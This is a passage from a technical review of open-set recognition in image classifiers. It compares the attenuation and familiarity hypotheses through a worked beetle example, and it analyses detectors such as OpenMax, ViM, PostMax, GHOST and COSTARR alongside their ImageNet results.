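Rabinowitz and colleagues formally state the attenuation hypothesis as a recommendation that a robust open-set system integrate the pre-attenuation features F and the post-attenuation features H, in order to classify known inputs accurately while accepting few unknown ones. H helps with accuracy because it reflects the features that matter for the predicted class, while F helps with rejection because the class weights haven't yet shrunk the other features. Their detector, COSTARR, compares each vector with its average for the predicted class.

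They use the same distinction to explain older methods. MSP and MaxLogit depend only on H, so they miss unexpected features. OpenMax, from Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, measures distances in F without using the class weights. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that such methods tend to lose accuracy on known classes.

The recommendation and the causal claim could each be right without the other. Adding F could improve a detector for a reason unrelated to small weights, and small weights could hide a lot of information that no practical detector can use.

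### What trained weights look like

Rabinowitz and colleagues looked for small weights in Hiera-H, a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For each feature, they found the smallest, average and largest weight across the 1,000 classes. The largest was always well above zero and the smallest close to zero, while the average was nearer to zero than to the typical largest weight. They infer that every feature is useful for some class but has little effect on most classes. Plots of the weight distributions showed a similar concentration near zero in Hiera-H and in two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2-H.

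Random weights would produce much the same pattern, with the smallest near zero and the average closer to zero than to the largest. Among 1,000 weights drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, ignoring signs, the smallest will be around 0.001, the average about 0.8 and the largest about 3.4. The measurements confirm that small weights are common, but not that training put them where they would have to be for the hypothesis to hold. Comparing the trained weights with the same network's weights at the start of training would help show whether it did.

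For two of the known classes in their PASCAL photographs, Dietterich and Guyer plotted how much each feature actually contributed, on average, to the class logit. They showed only the 200 lowest and 200 highest values because all the others were near zero. The numbering on their plots runs to about 2,050 features, so roughly four in five contributed almost nothing. However, some of these features may have been inactive in images of those classes.

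Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrated the effect on unknown inputs by comparing 40 photographs of ImageNet class 389 with unknown images that Hiera-H assigned to the same class. The unknown images came from NINCO, a collection designed to exclude the ImageNet classes. The average logit was 8.959 for the known images and 8.143 for the unknown ones. In colour plots, the feature vectors of the two groups looked different, but multiplying them by the class weights greatly reduced the effect of the features that differed.

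The unknown images in this comparison were the ones with the highest confidence, so their logits were bound to be high. The example shows that such images exist but not how common they are. The averages also leave out the spread of logits within each group, which determines whether a gap of 0.8 is enough to separate the groups.

### Weighting, summing and the null space

A feature multiplied by a small weight can still be recovered. Dividing each entry of the unlisted animal's H by its weight gives F exactly, unless a weight is exactly zero. The filament entry is 15 times the beetle average in both F (3 against 0.2) and H (0.06 against 0.004). Cosine similarity misses this difference in H because the large entries dominate it. A distance that first divided each entry by its usual spread among beetles would be the same for F and H. How much information attenuation hides therefore depends partly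 on how the detector compares vectors.

The network does lose information when it adds up the entries of H. The unlisted animal gets 0.4 less than the average beetle from the first feature and 0.24 more from the second, but the logit is only the total. Many other feature vectors would give the same beetle logit of 4.525.

What one logit loses may still appear in another. Suppose the network also has a mayfly class with weights (0, 0, 1, 0.5):

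| Image | Beetle logit | Mayfly logit | MaxLogit | MSP | −E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average beetle | 4.605 | 0.25 | 4.605 | 0.987 | 4.618 |
| Unlisted animal | 4.525 | 4.25 | 4.525 | 0.568 | 5.090 |

The filaments and the case now have a large effect on the mayfly logit. MSP falls sharply because the softmax splits the probability between the two classes. MaxLogit still barely changes. The energy score makes the unlisted animal look more familiar than the beetle because it pools the evidence for both classes. All three scores are computed from the same two logits, so MaxLogit fails here because it ignores the second one.

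The weight measurements from Hiera-H suggest that this should happen often. If every feature has a large weight for some class, a strong activation of a feature that has a small weight for the beetle class should affect at least one other logit. The effect may be hard to notice, because each logit is a weighted sum of many features and their changes can cancel.

Some differences in F affect no logit at all. If the weight vectors form the rows of a matrix W, its null space is the set of vectors z for which Wz = 0. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out that adding any multiple of such a vector leaves the output unchanged:

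W(F + λz) = WF

In the network with beetles and mayflies, one such vector is z = (0, 0, 1, −2). It changes the beetle logit by 0.02 − 0.02 = 0 and the mayfly logit by 1 − 1 = 0. Adding it to the unlisted animal's features gives (2.6, 2.3, 4, 0.5), which produces the same two logits. MSP, MaxLogit and energy are therefore unchanged, and only a score that uses F can distinguish the two images.

This blind spot occurs because the third feature goes up while the fourth goes down, so the changes cancel. The mayfly weights for these features are 1 and 0.5, so small weights are not the cause. A detector that benefits from the null space therefore supports the advice to use F, but not the claim that attenuation by small weights causes the problem.

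With N features and C classes, the null space has at least N − C dimensions. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so changes to the features along at least 1,048 dimensions don't affect the logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *ViM* that some vision transformers have fewer features than classes. Such a network may have no null space, in which case its complete set of logits determines F exactly, no matter how many of the weights are small.

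Cook and colleagues used the null space to define a rejection score, NuSA, which is the share of a feature vector's length that lies outside the null space. They also added this quantity to the training objective. They tested NuSA on CIFAR-10 with five classes known and five unknown, and averaged the results over all 252 ways of choosing the classes. NuSA beat several standard outlier detectors but did worse than three that compare an input with nearby training examples or with the angles between them. The features came from a larger network that had been trained on all ten classes, including the five treated as unknown.

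Wang and colleagues used NuSA on a large convolutional network trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They tested it on photographs of textures, after removing four texture categories that overlapped with ImageNet classes. NuSA's AUROC was 95.5%, compared with 81.7% for MaxLogit and 86.9% for the best score based on logits or probabilities.

Scores of this type did worse on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. A related score, which measures how far F lies from the main directions of variation in the training features, had an AUROC of 76.8%, against 86.8% for MaxLogit. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the score's lack of information about which known class an image resembles. The iNaturalist result is more relevant than the texture result for a network that must detect new species, because a close-up of a texture differs from an ImageNet photograph in much more than its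 class.

### Ordinary variation in the ignored features

A high value in a feature that the beetle class ignores is suspicious only if beetle photographs usually have a low value there. This is plausible for tail filaments but not for gravel. Suppose the third and fourth features respond to gravel and leaves instead. A beetle on a gravel bed among fallen leaves might then have F = (3, 2, 3, 2.5). Its logit is 4.685, slightly above the beetle average, and its H is almost unchanged. But its F has a cosine similarity of only 0.72 with the average beetle, nearly as low as the 0.70 of the unlisted animal. A detector that relied on F would probably reject both animals.

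Research on neural collapse gives some reason to expect less variation of this kind. In neural collapse, the feature vectors of each class gather around their average late in training and line up with the class's weight vector. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) reports a similar tendency in test images. With the average training features subtracted, images from the training distribution had a higher average cosine similarity with the weight vector of their predicted class than out-of-distribution images did.

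If the alignment were perfect, every beetle photograph would have exactly the average training value for any feature with a beetle weight of zero, so even a small departure from that value would be a warning. In real test images the alignment is only approximate, so a detector has to tolerate some departure. An average cosine similarity also doesn't show which features are misaligned.

### When small weights fail to suppress a feature

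Rabinowitz and colleagues also predict false acceptances when feature values are large enough to raise the logit despite small weights. This would take an extreme image if only the filament weight were involved, since adding 2 to the beetle logit would require an additional activation of 100. It is more plausible when many features contribute. If 100 features each have a weight of 0.02, an extra activation of 1 in each is enough. The weights would have to be mostly positive, though, because contributions with mixed signs would largely cancel.

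The network accepted the unlisted animal for a different reason. Its body was beetle-like, and the small weights kept its other features from counting against it. When large features overwhelm small weights, the unfamiliar features produce the high score. Setting those weights to zero would then improve detection, but it would hardly help detect the unlisted animal.

DICE allows a rough check because it discards most of the last-layer weights, including many small positive ones. If small weights had been causing many unknown objects to be accepted as known, DICE should have clearly outperformed MaxLogit, but in Dietterich and Guyer's ImageNet tests it did only about as well. DICE changes other things too, so an improvement from one change could have offset a loss from another. Sun and Li reported substantial gains when the unknown images came from a different dataset. Overwhelmed weights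 may therefore matter more for unfamiliar kinds of image than for new classes of object.

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* describes a "familiarity trap" that can be explained without either route. If an unlisted beetle has nearly the same F as a listed one, its H is nearly the same too, so using both vectors would not help.

### Where the two hypotheses agree and differ

The familiarity hypothesis describes what makes existing scores fall. The attenuation hypothesis offers a reason why unfamiliar features affect those scores so little, and suggests how to build a better score. Both fit the beetle example. As the familiarity hypothesis predicts, the beetle logit would have dropped substantially if the unlisted animal had lacked a beetle-like body. The small weights explain why the filaments made no difference.

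*NECO* (2023) reports a finding that also fits both hypotheses. The features of known and unknown inputs tend to be orthogonal, so an unknown input has almost no component along the main directions of the known features. Such an input can be described as lacking familiar features. But if its feature vector is still fairly long, that length must lie in other directions, where a detector could look for it.

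The two hypotheses differ on where information is lost. Dietterich and Guyer suspect it never reaches F, because a network may respond only to the kinds of variation in its training images. Rabinowitz and colleagues think useful information reaches F and the class weights then suppress it. Both can be true of the same photograph. For example, an animal might have an odd leg joint that no feature responds to. Its tail filaments might activate a feature learned from mayflies, but the class weights could then suppress that activation.

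The practical disagreement is therefore over whether F contains usable evidence of novelty. One of Dietterich and Guyer's results suggests that it contains little. When they trained a network on 90 CIFAR-100 classes, the Mahalanobis distance, which uses all of F, had an AUROC of only 0.588, compared with 0.886 for MaxLogit. They speculate that MaxLogit would remain effective even if the features represented new classes well, because it considers only what is relevant to each class. However, the poor Mahalanobis result doesn't show that F lacks evidence of novelty, since another method might find it.

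Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, tested this more directly. He trained a 34-layer ResNet on the known classes, then trained an "oracle" detector to distinguish known from unknown images using only F. The oracle learned from labelled examples of the unknown classes, which a real system wouldn't have. He split CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes, and CIFAR-100 into 80 known and 20 unknown. For comparison, he trained another oracle on features from a network that had learned all the classes, including the unknown ones. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

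| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest on F, an outlier detector without unknown examples | 0.593 | 0.510 |
| MaxLogit | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle on F | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle on F from a network trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

The oracle on F beat MaxLogit on both datasets, so the features contained information about the unknown classes that MaxLogit didn't use. The isolation forest used the same features but did little better than chance, which shows how hard that information is to find without examples of the unknown classes.

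The bottom two rows are relevant to Dietterich and Guyer's suspicion that networks don't learn features for things they have never seen. On CIFAR-10, where the network had learned only six classes, training it on the unknown classes as well raised the oracle's AUROC by about 8 points. On CIFAR-100, where it had learned 80, the gain was only 2 points. A network trained on many classes seems to have most of the features needed to distinguish these unknowns, at least among small photographs from a single dataset.

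Garrepalli tested the oracle on new photographs of the same unknown classes it was trained on, so it could have learned to recognize those classes individually without learning anything that would help it detect other unknown classes. Its advantage over MaxLogit also can't be attributed to small weights alone. With 512 features and six known classes, at least 506 dimensions of F have no effect on any logit, and MaxLogit uses only the largest of the six logits. Training the same kind of oracle on all six logits would show how much of the gap comes from using only the largest.

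## Scores that use both features and logits

Garrepalli's oracle needed labelled examples of the unknown classes, but a practical score has to use evidence of novelty in F that can be identified using only images of the known classes. The general approach is to record the network's typical outputs for known images, measure how far a new image's outputs differ from them, and adjust the ordinary score accordingly.

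OpenMax, ViM, PostMax, GHOST and COSTARR are postprocessors that use both features and logits. Terrance Boult is a co-author of all of them except ViM, so they represent fewer than five independent lines of research. The unlisted animal from the beetle example, with its beetle-like body, tail filaments and sand case, is a useful test for each method. Its MaxLogit is 4.525, almost the same as the average beetle's 4.605.

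### OpenMax

OpenMax adds an output for "unknown" to a trained network. To set it up, an engineer takes the training images that the network classifies correctly and averages their activation vectors v within each class j, which gives a class mean M_j. The next step is to measure how far each of those images lies from its class mean and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest. The fitted curve estimates the probability that an image at distance d from M_j is an outlier for class j:

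Ψ_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j)/λ_j)^κ_j)

Here τ_j, λ_j and κ_j are the fitted shift, scale and shape. For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by activation and revises the top r of them, with r = 10 in the original experiments. The class at rank i keeps a fraction ω_j of its activation, and whatever the classes lose goes to the unknown output, which has index 0:

ω_j = 1 − ((r − i)/r) · Ψ_j(d_j)

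v̂_j = ω_j · v_j

v̂_0 = Σ_j (1 − ω_j) · v_j

A softmax over all these values, including v̂_0, gives the final probabilities. The system rejects the image if "unknown" has the largest probability or if the largest probability is below a threshold. The algorithm printed in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* has only the exponential where Ψ_j should be, but the paper's text describes the cumulative probability, as does *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017). Only the cumulative version makes rejection more likely as the distance grows.

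The original OpenMax compares the whole pattern of logits with the usual pattern for a class. Its activation vector consists of the logits, which are the output of the last layer before the softmax and have one value per class. *MetaMax* (2022) describes it the same way. Rabinowitz and colleagues' description of OpenMax as a method that uses only F therefore doesn't fit the original algorithm. Van den Bergh and colleagues use a later version that combines features and logits by measuring cosine distance between feature vectors and then revising the logits. Results from the two versions aren't interchangeable as evidence about F.

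Even the original version could detect the unlisted animal. Its beetle and mayfly logits are 4.525 and 4.25, while the average beetle has 4.605 and 0.25, so the distance between them is about 4. Suppose this is far outside the normal range for beetles, the animal is just as unusual for a mayfly, and the other logits are near zero. OpenMax then removes 90% of the beetle logit and 80% of the mayfly logit, leaving 0.45 and 0.85. It assigns the 7.47 it removed to the unknown output, which becomes by far the largest.

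An image whose F differs only along the null space would get the same result. Classes closely related to known ones are also hard to detect. Bendale and Boult note that an unlisted shark may produce a pattern too similar to a listed shark's, so they also kept the threshold on the largest probability.

They tested OpenMax on 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes and 15,000 fooling images. It handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than a softmax with the best threshold. They recommend tuning its settings with a sample of unknown images. Fitting the curve to more than 20 distances, for example, made OpenMax reject more unknown images but also more known ones.

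### ViM

Wang and colleagues also add an output for unknown images, but they compute its logit from F. Their method, ViM, first moves the origin of the feature space so that the biases disappear and each logit is a dot product. It then finds the principal subspace, which is spanned by the D directions that account for most of the squared length of the training features. Wang and colleagues estimated this subspace from 200,000 training images, setting D to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for the others.

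Any feature vector splits into a part inside this subspace and a residual R(F) outside it. The extra logit is the length of the residual times a constant a:

z_0 = a · ‖R(F)‖

The constant is the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual length, which puts the extra logit on the same scale as the others. ViM is the softmax probability of the extra output:

ViM(x) = exp(z_0) / (exp(z_0) + Σ_j exp(z_j))

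A high ViM value suggests an unknown image. The value isn't a calibrated probability, because the choice of a makes z_0 about as large as the top logit for a typical training image, so such an image gets a value not far below one half. ViM ranks images in the same order as a · ‖R(F)‖ + E(x), which adds a measurement from F to the energy score E(x), computed from the logits.

Wang and colleagues tested the sum and its two parts on BiT, the ImageNet network they had used to test NuSA. The table gives the AUROC in percent for four sets of unknown images.

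| Unknown images | Energy | Residual length | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 84.8 | 80.6 | 91.5 |
| Textures | 81.1 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| iNaturalist, species | 84.5 | 76.8 | 89.3 |
| ImageNet-O, chosen to fool detectors | 63.6 | 81.6 | 83.9 |

The combination beat both of its parts on every set, so the logits and the residual must contain partly different information. The gain over energy was smallest on iNaturalist, where two other methods did better than ViM. Wang and colleagues note that the iNaturalist images had the shortest residuals of the four sets, with an average length of 4.65 compared with 8.16 for textures.

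ViM is also limited because it uses one subspace for all the classes. A subspace that contains two vectors also contains their sum. If mayflies and caddisflies are among the training classes, the principal subspace will probably contain the directions for tail filaments and sand cases, along with the direction for a beetle's body. The unlisted animal, which combines all three, may then have no residual. ViM would reduce to the energy score, which rates this animal as more familiar than the average beetle. A detector needs a separate record for each class to detect that filaments are unusual on a beetle.

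### PostMax

PostMax keeps no such record, but it does use F. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, divide the largest logit by the feature magnitude:

q(x) = max_j z_j / ‖F‖

They compute q for every correctly classified training image and fit a single generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for values above some limit, to all the classes together. The score of a new image is the cumulative probability of its q under this distribution:

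p(x) = 1 − (1 + ξ(q − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

where u, β and ξ are the fitted location, scale and shape. A high p suggests a known class. The fit puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 without using any unknown images. It doesn't reorder the images, since p never falls as q rises, although it can produce ties at the ends of the scale. PostMax's ability to separate known from unknown therefore comes from the division.

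The ratio q is 4.605/3.61, or 1.27, for the average beetle and 4.525/5.22, or 0.87, for the unlisted animal. Its filaments and case make F longer but add almost nothing to the logit, so q falls.

Cruz and colleagues justify the division by their finding that unknown images tend to have larger features in modern ImageNet networks. However, the formula doesn't penalise large features as such. A logit equals ‖F‖ · ‖W_j‖ · cos(F, W_j) plus the bias, so dividing by ‖F‖ gives

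z_j / ‖F‖ = ‖W_j‖ · cos(F, W_j) + b_j / ‖F‖

With no bias, doubling every feature leaves q unchanged. The ratio falls when F points away from the class's weight vector, which happens when much of F's length lies in features with small weights for that class. In the COSTARR paper, Rabinowitz and colleagues similarly suggest that PostMax works because it weakly uses information that the class weights suppress.

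Van den Bergh and colleagues changed the denominator to ‖F‖ + 1, because dividing by a magnitude below 1 raises the logit. With no bias, this change multiplies the original ratio by ‖F‖/(‖F‖ + 1), which is 5/6 for a magnitude of 5 and 1/3 for a magnitude of 0.5. Very weak features therefore lower the score, which the original formula doesn't guarantee.

### GHOST

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, model each feature separately for each class. From the correctly classified training images of class j, they compute the mean μ_j,i and standard deviation σ_j,i of every feature i. This amounts to fitting a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, which ignores correlations between features. For a new image with predicted class m, GHOST adds up how many standard deviations each feature is from its mean and divides the logit by the total:

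s(x) = Σ_i |F_i − μ_m,i| / σ_m,i

GHOST(x) = z_m / s(x)

A high score suggests a known class. Suppose the four features have standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 among beetle photographs. A beetle with F = (3.5, 1.5, 0.4, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean in every feature, so s is 4, the logit is 4.708 and the score is 1.18. The unlisted animal is within one standard deviation of the mean on both body features, but 14 standard deviations from it on filaments and 24 on sand cases. Its s is 39.4 and its score is 0.11.

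GHOST can also learn which features vary harmlessly. The photograph of a beetle among leaves on gravel had F = (3, 2, 3, 2.5), and its background activated the third and fourth features. If beetle photographs often differ in their backgrounds, these two features might each have a standard deviation of 1. Then s is 5.2 and the score is 0.90, which is much closer to the ordinary beetle's score than to the unlisted animal's.

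A real network has far more features, so each one has less effect on s. A value drawn from a Gaussian is on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean. With 2,048 features, an ordinary known image would have an s of roughly 1,600. One feature 20 standard deviations from its mean would raise that by little more than 1%. GHOST therefore depends on many features being somewhat unusual, and it could miss an image in which only one feature is very unusual.

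The Gaussian model is a working assumption. In the GHOST paper, Rabinowitz and colleagues extend mathematical results about the weights of simple networks by analogy to the features of deep ones. They consider a general proof unlikely and rely on experiments instead. They prefer means and standard deviations to OpenMax's Weibull fits because one mislabelled training image can dominate a curve fitted to the most extreme distances. GHOST also doesn't require choosing a tail size or distance measure.

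### COSTARR

COSTARR compares the image with the average of its predicted class, as GHOST does, but it uses H as well as F and measures an angle instead of a sum of deviations. Its first step is to put the logits on a fixed scale. Let z_min and z_max be the smallest and largest logits, over all classes, among the correctly classified training images. The normalised logit is

g(z) = (z − z_min) / (z_max − z_min)

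with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The same two constants apply to every class and every image, so the order of the logits doesn't change, apart from ties at the limits. Rabinowitz and colleagues avoid softmax at this step to preserve the overall size of the logits.

The class with the largest logit is the predicted class m. COSTARR computes H_m for that class and joins it to the end of F:

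V_m(x) = [F, H_m]

With four features, V_m has eight entries. During set-up, the engineer computes this vector for every correctly classified training image of each class and stores the class average, V̄_m. The similarity is the cosine between the new vector and this average, moved from the range −1 to 1 onto the range 0 to 1:

sim(x) = ½ · (1 + V_m(x) · V̄_m / (‖V_m(x)‖ · ‖V̄_m‖))

The final score is the similarity times the normalised top logit:

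COSTARR(x) = g(z_m) · sim(x)

A high score again suggests a known class. If the logits in the beetle example run from 0 to 5, the normalised logits are 0.921 for the average beetle and 0.905 for the unlisted animal, too close to separate the two. The average beetle has a similarity of exactly 1, so its score is 0.921. For the unlisted animal, the dot product of the two eight-entry vectors is 23.99 and the product of their lengths is 30.36, so the cosine is 0.790, the similarity is 0.895 and the score is 0.81.

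COSTARR therefore widens the gap from 0.016 to 0.11. The unlisted animal would score 0.90 if the similarity used only H, and 0.77 if it used only F. Joining the vectors gives a result between the two, so in this example including H makes the animal harder to detect.

The beetle on gravel has a normalised logit of 0.937 and a similarity of 0.906, for a score of 0.85. A threshold of 0.83 would accept the beetle and reject the unlisted animal, but the margin is small. COSTARR stores no standard deviations, so it can't take into account that gravel varies among beetle photographs while tail filaments don't.

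### The probabilistic reading of COSTARR

Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret the score as an estimate of the probability that the image belongs to a known class and that the classifier has named it correctly. They treat the similarity as the probability that the image is known, given that the predicted class is m, and the normalised logit as the probability of that prediction. Multiplying them gives

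P(prediction is m) · P(image is known | prediction is m) = P(image is known and prediction is m)

If the classifier is accurate on known images, the predicted class is usually the true class, so the right-hand side is close to the probability that the image is known and truly belongs to class m. They multiply by the logit to cancel P(prediction is m) in the denominator of the conditional probability.

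The argument assumes that the classifier is accurate, that a cosine behaves like a conditional probability, and that a rescaled logit behaves like the probability of a class. The logit assumption is doubtful when several logits are high. The unlisted animal has normalised logits of 0.905 for beetle and 0.85 for mayfly, which add up to 1.755, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive predictions can't add up to more than 1. The method also doesn't adjust the similarity to match observed frequencies, so a COSTARR score of 0.81 doesn't mean that 81% of images with that score are known and correctly named.

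Thresholding only requires the scores to be well ordered, and Rabinowitz and colleagues expect the ordering to be reliable even when the values aren't calibrated. They acknowledge that the interpretation may not fully explain COSTARR's advantage, because its lead over PostMax was largest on ResNet-50, the least accurate network they tested.

This interpretation fails when the network misclassifies an image from a known class. If the network mistakes a mayfly for a beetle, COSTARR compares the mayfly with the average beetle. The similarity is likely to be low, so the system may reject the image even though mayflies are a known class. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that this rejection can be useful, since a wrong label may cause errors later.

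Such a rejection lowers AUROC but doesn't affect OOSA or AUOSCR, which count a known image as correct only if its label is right. If the mayfly looked enough like a beetle for its feature vector to be close to the beetle average, the similarity would be high and the system would probably accept the wrong label.

### What the COSTARR formula implies

Two further properties follow from the formula. They are inferences from the algebra, not claims that Rabinowitz and colleagues make.

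Multiplying F by a positive constant c leaves the similarity unchanged. H_m grows by the same factor as F, and so does the joined vector:

[cF, cH_m] = c · [F, H_m]

The factor cancels when the cosine divides by the vector's length. Feature magnitude can therefore affect COSTARR only through the logit, where larger features usually raise the score. If every feature of the unlisted animal doubled, its similarity would still be 0.895, but its beetle logit would be 9.05. That is above the range, so the normalised logit would be 1 and the score would rise from 0.81 to 0.90.

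COSTARR's similarity measures only direction, which fits poorly with one part of the attenuation hypothesis. Rabinowitz and colleagues recommend measures that take feature magnitude into account without the weights, because large features can overwhelm small weights. COSTARR's similarity can detect large values in the wrong features because they turn the vector away from the class average. But an unknown image whose F is unusually long and points in the usual direction would look very familiar. GHOST would be more likely to detect it, since each feature would be further from its mean.

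The other property concerns the balance between F and H. A class's weights are the same for every image, so each entry of the average H_m is the average of the feature times its weight. The dot product in the similarity can then be written using F alone, with F̄ as the average feature vector of class m:

V_m · V̄_m = Σ_i F_i · F̄_i + Σ_i (W_m,i · F_i) · (W_m,i · F̄_i) = Σ_i (1 + W_m,i²) · F_i · F̄_i

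The squared lengths take the same form. Joining F and H is therefore equivalent to computing a cosine similarity in F with feature i's term multiplied by 1 + W_m,i². H adds no information beyond F and the predicted class, but it gives more importance to features with large weights. Because the weights are squared, a feature that counts against the class gains as much importance as one that counts equally strongly for it.

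In the beetle example, the four factors are 2, 1.64, 1.0004 and 1.0001, so the two body features count considerably more. But if no weight is larger than 0.1, every factor lies between 1 and 1.01. H is then at most a tenth as long as F, and the joined similarity is almost the same as the similarity in F.

The scale of the weights is partly arbitrary. Suppose the beetle network had weights ten times smaller and features ten times larger. Every logit and prediction would be the same, but the cosine for the unlisted animal would fall from 0.790 to 0.703, close to the 0.702 for F alone, and its COSTARR score would fall from 0.81 to 0.77. Scaling F and H to equal length before joining them would remove this dependence. No particular way of combining the two vectors follows from the attenuation hypothesis, and Rabinowitz and colleagues encourage users to try other combinations and normalisations.

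In some networks, including ResNet-50, the features can't be negative. All the terms in the dot product are then zero or positive, so the cosine is at least 0 and the similarity is at least 0.5. Multiplying the normalised logit by the similarity can therefore at most halve it. An unknown image with a normalised logit of 0.9 would score at least 0.45, however much its features differed from the class average, which is higher than any known image with a normalised logit of 0.4 could score.

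### Data and cost

All five methods need the network's training images or similar images of the known classes, so someone who has downloaded only the network can't set them up. OpenMax, GHOST and COSTARR also need enough correctly classified images of each class to estimate its average.

The table shows what each method uses from a new image and roughly how many numbers it has to store for a network like ResNet-50, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes.

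| Method | From the new image | Stored numbers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax, original version | all logits | 1 million |
| ViM | F and all logits | 2.1 million |
| PostMax | length of F and largest logit | 3 |
| GHOST | F and largest logit | 4.1 million |
| COSTARR | F, H and largest logit | 4.1 million |

COSTARR stores one mean per class, here with 4,096 entries. The full set of means is only twice the size of the network's last layer, and an implementation could halve it by storing only the average of F and multiplying that average by the class weights when needed. To score an image, COSTARR computes one Hadamard product and one cosine, both for the predicted class, so this step takes no longer with 1,000 classes than with ten.

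The class means may be slightly misleading. Because the network was fitted to its training images, their features may lie closer to the class average than those of new images from the same classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues say that separate images would be better for computing the means, but they used the ImageNet training set because their networks were already trained. An engineer who also set the threshold on training images might reject too many new images from known classes. Choosing the threshold on separate validation images, as OOSA requires, avoids this problem, but OOSA also requires a sample of unknown images, which COSTARR itself doesn't need.

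## Results on ImageNet with five architectures

Rabinowitz and colleagues presented COSTARR at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025. In all their experiments, the known classes were the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used five networks that others had trained on those classes: the convolutional networks ResNet-50 (the oldest of the five), ConvNeXt-L and ConvNeXtV2-H, and the vision transformers ViT-H and Hiera-H.

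Their unknown images came from four collections. The 10,000 photographs from iNaturalist show only plants, and the roughly 5,100 images from Textures show only textures. OpenImage-O has 17,632 photographs of varied subjects. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked each one for objects from the ImageNet classes.

Rabinowitz and colleagues chose the thresholds for OOSA using 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a later set of photographs of the same 1,000 classes, and 10,000 images from OpenImage-O as unknowns. For each method and network, they took the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on this mixture. They then combined each of five batches of 10,000 ImageNet validation images with each unknown set, applied the threshold, and averaged the results over the five batches.

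The test images for OpenImage-O are the 7,600 left over from this step, so the threshold was chosen on unknowns from the same source. Engineers would seldom have such a representative sample, so the OpenImage-O scores probably overstate how well any of the methods would do in use. Every method had the same advantage, so it doesn't obviously favour COSTARR. The other three sets better test whether a threshold still works on a different kind of unknown image.

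### COSTARR's lead over the other scores

NINCO is the most informative of the four sets because its images are varied and none should show a known class. These are the OOSA scores on it:

| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.675 | 0.641 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.707 | 0.692 | 0.714 | 0.744 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.734 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
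| ViT-H | 0.737 | 0.721 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Hiera-H | 0.744 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.788 |

COSTARR came first on all five networks, but its lead varied widely. Each test has nearly 16,000 images. On ResNet-50, COSTARR handled about 290 more images correctly than MSP, the next best method. On ConvNeXtV2-H, its lead over PostMax was about 16 images.

COSTARR also had the highest OOSA on the other three sets with every network. The next table gives its lead in percentage points over the best competing method, which was PostMax in every case except ResNet-50 on NINCO.

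| Network | iNaturalist plants | NINCO | OpenImage-O | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| ViT-H | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Hiera-H | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Outside NINCO, the lead was around one point on the two transformers and about half a point on ConvNeXtV2-H. The comparison with MaxLogit is more relevant to the two hypotheses, because MaxLogit is the score Dietterich and Guyer studied. COSTARR beat MaxLogit by 2.4 to 6.5 points on NINCO. MaxLogit was also worse than MSP in 18 of the 20 combinations of network and unknown set, although it had done slightly better than MSP on the small benchmarks of Vaze and colleagues.

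COSTARR also ranked first on AUOSCR in all 20 combinations. On ConvNeXtV2-H with NINCO, it led PostMax by 0.9 points on AUOSCR and 1.1 points on AUROC, compared with 0.1 points on OOSA. COSTARR therefore ordered the images somewhat better than PostMax, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared at the threshold chosen beforehand.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested two methods from the top of OpenOOD, a public leaderboard for OOD detection. SCALE rescales the features inside the network, and NNGuide adjusts the network's confidence by comparing an image with stored training images. OOSA was lower with NNGuide than with MSP in all 20 combinations, and lower with SCALE than with MSP in 19. This is surprising, since MSP is a baseline from 2017. The two methods' settings may not have suited these networks, though Bitterwolf and colleagues had similar trouble when they ran other detectors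 on NINCO. Many of those detectors didn't consistently beat MSP, and a plain nearest-neighbour score did much worse on the transformer they examined most closely.

In their results, the best detector on NINCO used the feature vector F for all but one of 26 networks. ViM and two versions of the Mahalanobis distance were among the strongest, but Rabinowitz and colleagues did not test COSTARR against any of the three. They also left out GHOST, which they had published earlier in 2025 and tested on ImageNet networks. Their results therefore show that COSTARR improves on PostMax and the logit-based scores, but not that it is the best available use of F.

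### A higher published score on Textures

One competitor, *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026), has a better published result than COSTARR. It adds together two measures of how unusual an image is. The first is the distance from the image's feature vector, scaled to length 1, to those of the nearest training images. The second is a Mahalanobis distance computed from the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer, so it draws on early layers as well as late ones.

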